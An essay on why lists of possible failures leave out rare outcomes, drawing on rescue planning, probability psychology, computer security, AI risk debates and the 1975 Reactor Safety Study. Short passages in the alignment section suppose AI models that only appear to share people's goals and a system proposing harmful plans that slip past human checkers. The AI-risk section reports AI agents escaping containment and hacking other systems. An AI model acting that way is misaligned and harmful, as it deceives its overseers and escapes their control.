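Search and rescue planners are unusual in that their standard method assigns a probability to the catch-all category. They divide a map into segments, estimate the chance that the missing person is in each, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. After each unsuccessful search, they shift probability towards the places they haven't searched.

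If planners start with a low estimate of the chance that a missing hunter is outside the search area, they can delay extending the search by days. Suppose each sweep has a 50% chance of finding him if he is in the area. If planners start with a 17% chance that he is outside it, two failed sweeps raise that to 45%. If they start with 5%, they need four failed sweeps to reach about the same figure. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, reports that the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person has left the search area and planners have been too slow to extend it.

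Hill gave 32 experienced search planners a map and a fictional case of a missing hunter. Half of them considered five ways he could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the probability that he was outside it, in the "rest of the world", rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five segments inside the area, and their average estimate for the rest of the world fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. The effect was much smaller than in the car study. The planners had given an estimate before they unpacked anything, which may have made them reluctant to move far from it, and they had been trained to take the rest of the world seriously. More experienced planners did not appear to be less susceptible to the effect.

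### When more detail makes an outcome seem less likely

Support theory implies that unpacking should generally raise an estimate, but some experiments have found no rise, or even a fall. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared people's estimates for broad and unpacked descriptions of the same events, and found no evidence of the predicted effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that unpacking a category into typical examples had no effect on estimates, while unpacking it into untypical examples lowered them. They explain this by saying that people interpret a category narrowly, through its typical members. For example, "death from a natural cause" presumably already suggests heart disease or cancer, so mentioning them would add little, while mentioning asthma would draw attention to something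 less common.

Narrow interpretation would explain how people can overlook a worst case even without wishful thinking, because the worst member of a category is rarely typical. The chatbot team may have pictured only an embarrassing newspaper story because most bad answers are merely embarrassing. The best member of a category is just as untypical, so a team that wrote "the launch goes well" would probably not picture a national health service adopting the product.

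It also complicates the advice to unpack. A team that replaces "serious harm" with two exotic accidents "or some other serious harm" could end up less worried than before. Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) reports six studies in which more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already call the details to mind. In their account, longer descriptions are harder to process, and people take that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which estimates for all the possibilities add up to less than 100%. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely the reverse was. Most people know little that favours either answer, and the same may be true of an unfamiliar kind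 of disaster.

Another difficulty is that people tend to spread probability evenly over however many lines a list has. Someone who knows nothing about *K* possibilities has some reason to give each a probability of 1/*K*. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes evidence that people generally drift towards these equal shares, and reports two studies in which they did so even when they could give a range instead of a single number. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* accordingly models a judged probability as a mixture of support for the event and a prior belief about the whole set.

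This casts doubt on even the modest correction in the car study. An equal share is 14% on a diagram with seven branches and 25% on one with four, so the rise in "other" from 7.8% to 14.0% or 22.7% might come more from the shorter diagram than from anyone remembering the missing causes. A team could also inflate its estimate of disaster just by adding lines. If a list had five ordinary outcomes and a catch-all, an equal share for the catch-all would be 17%, and splitting it into three lines would raise its total to 38%. A higher figure after unpacking is therefore weak evidence that the estimate has improved. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability, so it may help to ask how many launches in 1,000 would end in a death.

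### Starting with a blank page

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the possibilities. A team drawing up a risk list has to produce its own, and the evidence about that task is less direct. People testing explanations often concentrate on one possible cause and ignore information about the others. Hill cites research by Klein on fire commanders and other emergency managers, who rarely compared several options and usually took the first satisfactory one that came to mind. This can be sensible in a fire, when a quick decision matters more than a complete list, but it is a poor way to look for rare failures.

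Both this and the mixed results on unpacking may arise because people generate only a handful of possibilities, starting with whatever the question suggests. A typical example leads them to other likely outcomes more readily than an odd one does. If they stop after four or five, they are unlikely to think of a one-in-a-hundred outcome, whether good or bad.

Experience also seems to limit how severe an outcome people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues describe Kates's 1962 research on flood plain residents, who treated recent floods as roughly the largest they needed to worry about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of improving flood control to people's inability to picture floods that had never happened. Hoping to avoid a flood might lead residents to the same mistake, but their reliance on memory is enough to explain it. People might find an unprecedented harvest just as hard to picture,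 although Kates's work doesn't test that.

### An experiment to separate memory from motive

Neither view explains all the evidence. Hope can't explain why students forgot about ignition systems. The students in the planning studies wrote down detailed setbacks and still made the same optimistic forecasts as everyone else, so forgetting can't explain their optimism. Forgetting may matter mostly while people are writing the list, and motive may matter more afterwards, when they decide whether to take an outcome seriously. The two views make different predictions about what people will write down, which an experiment could test.

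The researchers would need an activity with good records, such as running a restaurant in its first year. They would use the records to choose ten bad outcomes and ten good ones that had each happened to about one restaurant in 100, with gains and losses of similar size. They would also match the outcomes on familiarity, using ratings from other people. Otherwise participants might mention fires more often than windfalls because newspapers report more fires.

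Every participant would read the same file about a real restaurant that was about to open. Half, chosen at random, would receive a bonus if the restaurant did well, and the rest would receive a fixed fee. This design would avoid a weakness of the tax-return experiments, in which the people with a stake also knew more about the case. Participants would then get a blank page and list as many possible outcomes of the restaurant's first year as they could. The instructions would not mention success, failure or any categories. Coders who didn't know how each participant was paid would record which of the 20 outcomes were missing from each list.

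The percentages below are invented, but they show the pattern that each view predicts.

| Average share of participants who omit an outcome | Bonus, bad outcomes | Bonus, good outcomes | Fixed fee, bad outcomes | Fixed fee, good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If only memory matters | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| If hope also matters | 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

If people on a fixed fee also left out more bad outcomes than good ones, the strong claim would be true but the bonus couldn't be the reason. If both groups left out more good outcomes, the strong claim would be false, at least for restaurants. The researchers could also include mild and severe failures of equal frequency to test whether severity itself makes people more likely to leave out an outcome.

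Afterwards, participants would see all 20 outcomes, say which ones they had considered but not written down, and estimate how often each occurs. That would help to distinguish outcomes they forgot from those they dismissed, although people may not remember accurately what they had considered. A harder problem is that a bonus of a few dollars tied to a stranger's restaurant is a much weaker motive than a year's work on one's own product. Even if the bonus made no difference, hope could still matter in a company about to launch.

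## The view that worst cases already receive too much attention

Sceptics think a frightening outcome tends to take over a discussion, however unlikely it is, and push aside duller problems that are already doing harm. They worry that this will happen once somebody on the chatbot team mentions the deaths. Like the finding about rare causes of death, most of their evidence concerns outcomes that someone has already named, so it shows little about which outcomes people leave off a list.

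### Acting as if the worst were certain

When a moderator at a security conference asked a panel of cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios, they described attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who spoke later that day, said his own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010), he describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty".

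Schneier has four objections to worst-case thinking. It considers a decision's risks but not its benefits. It requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can do. It can justify opposite decisions. For example, planes that fly near volcanic ash might crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs won't reach transplant patients in time. And it rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

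The volcanic ash example is a good argument against a one-sided list, but the remedy is to add the transplant patients to the list. The chatbot team would also have to consider the people who would get worse advice elsewhere if it cancelled the launch. The objection about proof is less clear-cut, because Schneier also thinks that anyone proposing a change should have to justify it. He accepts a burden of proof as long as someone can meet it.

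### Probability neglect

Schneier relies on examples, but psychologists have tested part of his complaint. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome is and pay too little attention to how likely it is, especially when it arouses strong emotions. His clearest evidence, in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), comes from a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment that carried a risk of either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

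| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock, when each was 99 times as likely.

Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and students read either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the average payment rose from $71 for the lower risk to $194 for the higher one, an increase of 173%. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, an increase of 81%. Sunstein expected the gruesome description to produce the smaller increase, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.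 Both increases were far smaller than the tenfold increase in risk, so the students were fairly insensitive to probability even without the gruesome details.

People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as if it were zero. In a study Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. One person can sensibly ignore a tiny risk, but regulators have to think about whole populations. If 200 million people each face a risk of one in 500,000, about 400 of them will be harmed.

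Sunstein therefore expects too much regulation of small risks that come easily to mind and too little of large ones that don't. This is compatible with the memory view, because a team could overlook a worst case until somebody names it and then overreact to it.

### The reward for listing everything

Another argument for scepticism comes from computer security, where people tend to remember the warnings that came true. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* is an essay named after a slogan in that field, which rudely tells people to provide a proof of concept (a working demonstration of an attack) or leave. According to the essay, researchers get little credit for correctly dismissing an attack, because the answer seems obvious in hindsight. They also lose little by wrongly calling an attack important, because people soon forget. The safest course is therefore to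 list every possible failure and take credit when some of them happen.

If a consultant lists 50 failures, each with an independent 4% chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. For a colleague who lists only five of them, the chance is 18%. The consultant will usually look wise, even though on average 48 of the 50 failures don't happen.

The essay adds that alarming predictions raise security researchers' pay and that the field attracts people who already think the problem is serious. Inexperienced attackers also underestimate defenders, so many attacks that look convincing on paper fail in practice. The slogan is meant to correct this by reserving praise for people who can demonstrate a flaw. In one version of an invented example, a partygoer warns a programmer about a weakness, and they agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have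 worked. In the other, the programmer insists on a demonstration, and the partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a real flaw.

A commenter on the essay remarks that nobody should want a proof of concept for a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and suggests that people who have only arguments should admit they are unsure. The essay gives no count of warnings and outcomes to show how common over-listing is. Its author thinks the AI safety researchers they have met are sincere.

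The incentives may be different inside a company. An outside critic can gain from a long list of dangers, but a member of the chatbot team who raises the possibility of deaths may delay the launch and annoy colleagues, and no one will thank her for the warning if nobody dies. Asking both to give a probability for each danger would help, because someone could later check whether about 4% of the dangers rated at 4% happened.

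### Future catastrophes and present harms

In the AI debate, the main version of this view is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

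Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people who present AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites reporting that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up kill lists in Gaza. An AI system that obeys its operators can do such harm, so people debating whether machines will escape control may overlook it. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also says there are many real risks, but that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

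Some critics suspect a commercial motive. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (Democracy Now!, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that executives market their systems as all-powerful and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The investor David Sacks makes the same charge against Anthropic, but he usually argues that frightened politicians will pass rules that protect established companies from competition. Gebru expects too little regulation and Sacks expects too much, so evidence for one argument doesn't automatically support the other.

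In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI doom reduces public concern about present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

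Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051), and there was no such fall in the larger third experiment. Participants there also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever items they had read.

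*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates this result by treating it as proof that the distraction claim is false. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether doom talk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

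Evidence about institutions is more limited. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that only 28 (1.3%) were about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to argue that research on catastrophes is crowding out everything else, at least by number of papers. But none of the papers named Black communities, and only about 11% mentioned harm to people. Most research on racial harms is classed as AI ethics, so a count of safety papers would miss it. The critics may therefore be right about neglect even if catastrophe research isn't the cause.

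Experts' worries are also more varied than public debate suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025–2030 from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralization of power and disinformation. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

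*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at the causal claims behind the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that the success of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the worry. More investment could also help to pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the point about causation is sound. The critics haven't proved their case, though they may still be right.

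The two kinds of harm can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make later catastrophes more likely. Speculative risks can also become real, and by September 2026, AI agents had broken out of containment and hacked into other systems. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that recent reports of AI's destructive power are reason for fear and aggressive regulation. Science and Culture Today treats the same incidents as evidence of poor security, which the nuclear industry has also had without ending the world. The incidents show that agents can escape containment, but both sides still need arguments about how much worse an escape could get.

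### When it makes sense to assume the worst

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often assume the worst on purpose. They do this for several different reasons, and confusing those reasons leads to bad arguments.

Rare failures matter most clearly when an opponent is looking for them. Suppose ten people check the plans of an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. If one harmful plan in a million would get past them, a capable system may find that plan and propose it. The chatbot team faces a milder version of this problem if some users try to extract dangerous advice.

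A bad result can also be likely without any opponent, when most possible results are bad. Some researchers argue that training could produce many more AI models that only appear to share people's goals than models that really do. The risk then depends on how common such models are, because the training process has no intent to produce them. If half of the possible models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about 50%. Treating the training process as an enemy would overstate the danger.

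Cryptographers design codes as if an eavesdropper could intercept every message. This is rarely true, but the assumption is convenient because a code that survives those conditions will also work in easier ones. The approach is useful only if the hard version of the problem has a solution, and some machine-learning researchers object that most worst-case assumptions make their problems impossible to solve.

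Another reason concerns where extra work does the most good. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research progresses, a little more research helps about 25 times as much when the chance of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore prepare for a situation somewhat worse than she expects, and someone who thinks it almost certain should prepare for a better one.

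Small risks can also add up. A terrorist might join the team that labels an AI system's training data and corrupt the data, though this is improbable. But if 100 such dangers are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.5%. A long list of far-fetched failures can be worth writing when any one of them would be disastrous and most are easy to prevent.

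Finally, because plans are usually too optimistic, people can overcorrect and assume that things will go badly. That optimism supports a correction of roughly the size of the usual error. The thesis students described earlier took about 64% longer than they had predicted, which is a reason to allow more time but not to assume that a student will never finish.

### Naming an outcome without predicting it

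Much of the sceptics' argument concerns how people treat a worst case after it has been listed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that research can show that a system could fail in a certain way without establishing a probability of extinction. Schneier's objection to treating the worst case as certain is therefore not a reason to leave it off a list.

He also separates imagination from thinking too sharply for this stage of the work. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms that people named with and without the help of stories. Without stories, three categories made up 79% of the answers: worse health, loss of services or benefits, and loss of privacy. People who discussed a story interactively named a wider range, including political harms and violence that technology makes easier. Imagination helped people list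 more kinds of harm, though the analysis didn't measure whether the extra harms were likely or severe.

Some of the objection still holds. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely risk made people more worried, even when most of the discussion was credible reassurance. A team therefore can't rely on readers to treat "fatal advice" as only a possibility. Printing the probability beside it may not be enough either, since participants in the shock study knew the exact probability and still largely ignored it. Comparisons with familiar risks seem to help a little. In another study Sunstein describes, public outrage about a hazard affected people about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and such comparisons reduced this to about 2,000-fold.

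The objection about resources also still holds. Adding an outcome to a list takes almost no effort, but testing for it takes time that the team could spend on something else. If the team can run only ten tests, and the list has 50 dangers with no probabilities or severities, the team has no good way to choose which ones to test.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records the view that AI doom is too speculative for any probability estimate to be valid. People usually offer this as a reason to worry less. But Sunstein, who criticizes worst-case thinking, allows that when people can't assign probabilities, they may do well to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following this rule would give the worst case more weight, though it is little help when every option has a terrible worst case, as in Schneier's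 choice between a nuclear plant that might melt down and a power shortage that might end in anarchy.

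## The view that no list of failures can be complete

Even a team with no stake in its product, an excellent memory and a sensible attitude to rare disasters would leave gaps in its list of failures. Some engineers and security specialists conclude that safety shouldn't depend on a complete list. They would rather design a system so that unlisted failures do little harm.

The nuclear industry ran into this problem early. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium for American weapons, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the small malfunctions and mistakes that could lead to it. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures. One reason was that its staff had trouble imagining every possible path to failure, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history of such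 calculations.

### Removing an assumption instead of blocking an attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, explains the idea with an example from computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is his invented conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. He calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". Security mindset adds the rarer skill of looking for the assumptions that safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

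Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer must still recover the passwords to check them, and a thief may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, because a thief who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven.

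A programmer with security mindset stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type. The programmer no longer needs to assume that the file is unreadable, so she doesn't need a complete list of the ways to read it. Yudkowsky would still protect the file, in case someone breaks the hash.

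He also suggests writing down the "safety-story", the reasons for believing that a system is secure, as plain facts that someone can check. For example, he replaces "nobody can guess the password" with the statements that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as one of 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) equally likely strings, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, the chance of guessing a particular password is below one in 1,000. The limit on tries holds if the system accepts one attempt per second on each connection and an attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, which keeps the total below about 800 billion.

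But those limits apply only to someone using the login page. A thief who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on other computers. At a billion guesses a second, a trillion would take 17 minutes, and all 1.1 quadrillion would take 13 days. People can evidently leave an assumption off a list as easily as they can leave off an attack. Yudkowsky introduces the exercise as advice "that's probably not going to work".

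Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online explanation of the same ideas, has a story about a forgotten assumption. A builder stores a password on a machine inside a fortress and proves mathematically that the program can only answer "yep" or "nope", but never considers how long it takes to answer. A cryptographer points out that the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character therefore takes slightly longer to reject, and someone who times enough refusals can work out the whole password.

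Removing an assumption is still better than blocking one more attack, because a single change can block many attacks, including some that nobody has imagined. The evidence for the wider claim is thin. In a dialogue where Yudkowsky wrote both sides, a security professional says that people without security mindset always fail if a system is at all complex, but the support offered is a set of examples.

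### Asking what is ruled out

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar approach to predicting the future, which was to replace the question "What will happen?" with "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" (*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, 2008). He was writing about forecasts of AI progress, but the question also works for lists of failures. A team that asks what will happen tends to list whatever seems likely, but if it asks what is prohibited, an outcome stays on the list until somebody finds a good reason to remove it.

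The chatbot team could apply this to the risk that its product tells someone to stop taking a drug they need. The team might give four reasons for removing that risk from the list.

| Reason offered | Does it rule the outcome out? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot learned from reliable medical sources | No, because it can combine true statements into bad advice |
| Its instructions forbid it to tell anyone to stop a drug | No, because AI models sometimes fail to follow instructions |
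| It gave no such advice in 500 test questions | No, because a chatbot that did so 0.6% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts |
| It can send only passages that a pharmacist has approved | Partly: it can't write new bad advice, but it can send a sound passage to the wrong patient |

At a rate of 0.6%, 100,000 questions a month would produce 600 dangerous answers a month. The outcome therefore stays on the list, even if most of the team think it unlikely. The exercise also suggests what to change, because only the restriction to approved passages removes a whole class of bad answers.

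Somebody still has to think of an outcome before anyone can ask whether it is prohibited. The team can reduce this problem by starting from a harm, such as "a user dies because of our answer", and asking what would prevent it. This helps because there are far fewer kinds of unacceptable harm than ways they can happen. Formal hazard analysis starts in much the same way.

The question can also admit too many outcomes. No law of physics forbids a meteorite from hitting a nuclear plant, but early regulators didn't regard that as a credible accident. People can know that an outcome is possible without knowing how much to spend guarding against it. One commenter on the 2008 post complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a sudden leap in AI ability was possible and then implied that it was inevitable.

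Ruling something out is a strong claim, and it can be wrong if one of its premises is false. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, applied his question to AI. He allowed three paths, including one in which programmers gradually push a system up to average human ability, which he thought less likely but couldn't exclude. He ruled out a world in which many specialized AIs trade skills and improve together, a view he attributed, with some doubt, to the economist Robin Hanson. One of his reasons was that programmers writing a new AI program didn't reuse what other programs had learned. They do now, since many products start from a model that another company trained. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because he had allowed for such a change and had other reasons for his conclusion. But one of his reasons no longer holds, which readers can see only because he wrote it down.

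### What the Reactor Safety Study listed

Nuclear power provides a historical test of this view. American engineers tried to list the important accidents, experts criticized the list, and a serious accident followed within months. Regulators had previously required designers to plan for a set of credible accidents, such as a major pipe rupture. If the safety systems had enough backups, analysts didn't consider what would happen if those systems failed completely. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the work of more than 50 people, treated every failure as possible and assigned it a probability.

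When the first estimates were ready, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, compared the chance of a major accident to drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Critics objected that the odds in poker are far more certain. Those odds can be calculated from a complete list of possible hands, and nobody can make such a list for reactor accidents.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) made the same point more carefully in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, writing that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense". They thought the important question was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the overall risk.

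The reviewers disagreed about whether the study passed that test. Nobody had identified a new accident sequence that important in the three years since publication, and some reviewers took this to mean that the missing sequences added little risk. Others had a nagging feeling that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be confident that the total risk from known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was not very reassuring. If reactors had run for a combined 300 years without a meltdown, for example, the record alone would be strong evidence only against rates above about one in 100 per reactor per year, so any claim that meltdowns were much rarer would have to rest on the list.

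Lewis and colleagues couldn't say whether the estimated risk was too low or too high. Gaps in the list of failures pushed the estimate down, but leaving out workers' ability to improvise during an accident pushed it up. They were sure only that the range of uncertainty was too narrow. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when a television interviewer, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed that the direction of the error was unclear. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the results were probably pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

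In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. Ten weeks later, on 28 March, an accident began at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed and the reactor shut down, but the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Some of the cooling water escaped through the valve and the rest began to boil. The steam made the main pumps shake, so the operators switched them off, and part of the core melted.

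Engineers call this a small loss-of-coolant accident, a class the study had covered. The table, which draws on Bartel and the reviewers, shows how the study treated this and other classes.

| Class of accident | Treatment in the 1975 study |
|---|---|
| Small loss of coolant | Listed, and found to be more important than engineers had thought |
| Disturbances in normal operation, and human error | Listed as important |
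| Loss of all alternating-current power | Listed as important |
| Large loss of coolant | Listed, but found to be less important than engineers had thought |
| Fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start | Considered and judged negligible, which did not convince the reviewers |
| Accidents when the plant is not at full power | Left out |

Three Mile Island is weak evidence that analysts fail to think of dangerous accidents, because six months earlier Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulatory staff were not giving enough priority to small losses of coolant, disturbances and human error. As with sycophancy at OpenAI, the people responsible had the danger on their list but did too little about it.

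But "small loss of coolant" is a broad category, and listing it does not describe a stuck valve, a misleading indicator and operators who switch off the pumps. The team had also modelled only two reactors in detail before extending its results to 98 others with different equipment. Robert Budnitz, a former critic of the study who had served on the review group, said about 40 years later that it had missed no important sequences. That is hard to reconcile with the study's omission of every accident below full power, unless none of those accidents matters much.

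### Margins, layers and defaults

Engineers have several ways to protect people from accidents they haven't listed. The simplest is a safety margin. In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from a reactor by a distance that depended only on its power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The committee's rule required a five-mile exclusion zone for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, and would require 17 miles for one of three million kilowatts. The committee justified the rule by citing its own ignorance, and nobody had to predict how an accident would start to apply it. But the exclusion zones extended beyond the boundary of even the enormous Hanford site, and the rule soon proved unworkable.

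Another method is to add independent layers of protection, so that one layer still works when another fails. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both, both fail about once in 1,000. In 1965, consultants estimated the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower rate, a single reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before an accident. Officials recognized that the figures were unbelievable and traced much of the error to failures that shared a cause.

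The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky has little faith in seven hidden keys. He accepts extra layers as a fallback, but wants one main defence that is meant to hold by itself. Layers work best when they don't depend on how the accident started. For example, a containment building can hold back radioactive material from many kinds of meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the core was damaged, but the public received no significant dose of radiation.

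Conservative defaults go further by making the safe response automatic unless someone has approved another. If the chatbot team blocks a list of dangerous topics, the chatbot's answers on any topic the team forgets can hurt someone. If the team instead allows only approved topics, a user who asks about a forgotten one has to ask a pharmacist. Both lists will be incomplete, but the gaps in the second do much less harm. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an AI system that improves itself should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that nobody has to guess how fast it could improve.

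Sometimes the cautious choice takes almost no effort. Companies used to send customers emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received misdirected messages, including bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by using an address they controlled, without having to predict what anyone might send.

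In other cases the cost is higher. Arbital recommends fixing even a fault that would crash a space probe only when seven planets line up, because the fault shows that the design is wrong. It acknowledges that this may be a poor use of money for an ordinary word processor, whose developers can wait for complaints. A commenter there replies that the decision usually depends on costs and benefits. But to compare those, developers must estimate what could go wrong, so they again need a list.

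### What an incomplete list can still do

Lewis and colleagues criticized the Reactor Safety Study severely, but they wanted the NRC to use the study's methods more widely. A list with gaps can still be used to rank the known dangers and decide which deserve more money, even when nobody trusts the absolute probabilities. Regulators had concentrated on large losses of coolant, and the study gave them a reason to shift attention to small ones.

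It can also show where a particular repair would help. One of the two reactors the team examined could melt down if it failed to shut down after a disturbance. A device that automatically stopped certain pumps reduced that risk to a tenth of its previous value. Many other reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. Teller's distance rule could never have shown where the device would help, because it treated all reactors of the same power alike.

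The study's ranking identified the loss of all alternating-current power as important in 1975, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988. An omission can also distort the ranking. If analysts wrongly leave out fires, they will spend too much on the top-ranked danger among those that remain. Margins and layers limit the damage from that mistake, so combining them with a ranking works better than using either alone.

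### The completeness claim in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually includes the claims that the hazards have been identified and that each one has been controlled. Tests and calculations can support the second claim but do little to support the first, because nobody can test a safeguard against a hazard that nobody has identified. If a hazard has been missed, the system can be dangerous even when every test result is correct.

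The reviewers' standard for reactors is a reasonable target. A safety case can't prove that its list of hazards is complete, but it can include an argument that anything missing would add little to the risk. Ways to support that argument include describing who searched for hazards and how, comparing the list with accidents and near misses in similar systems, and asking outsiders to add to it. The outsiders need to be able to follow the argument. Lewis and colleagues found the calculations in the Reactor Safety Study so hard to trace that proper review was difficult.

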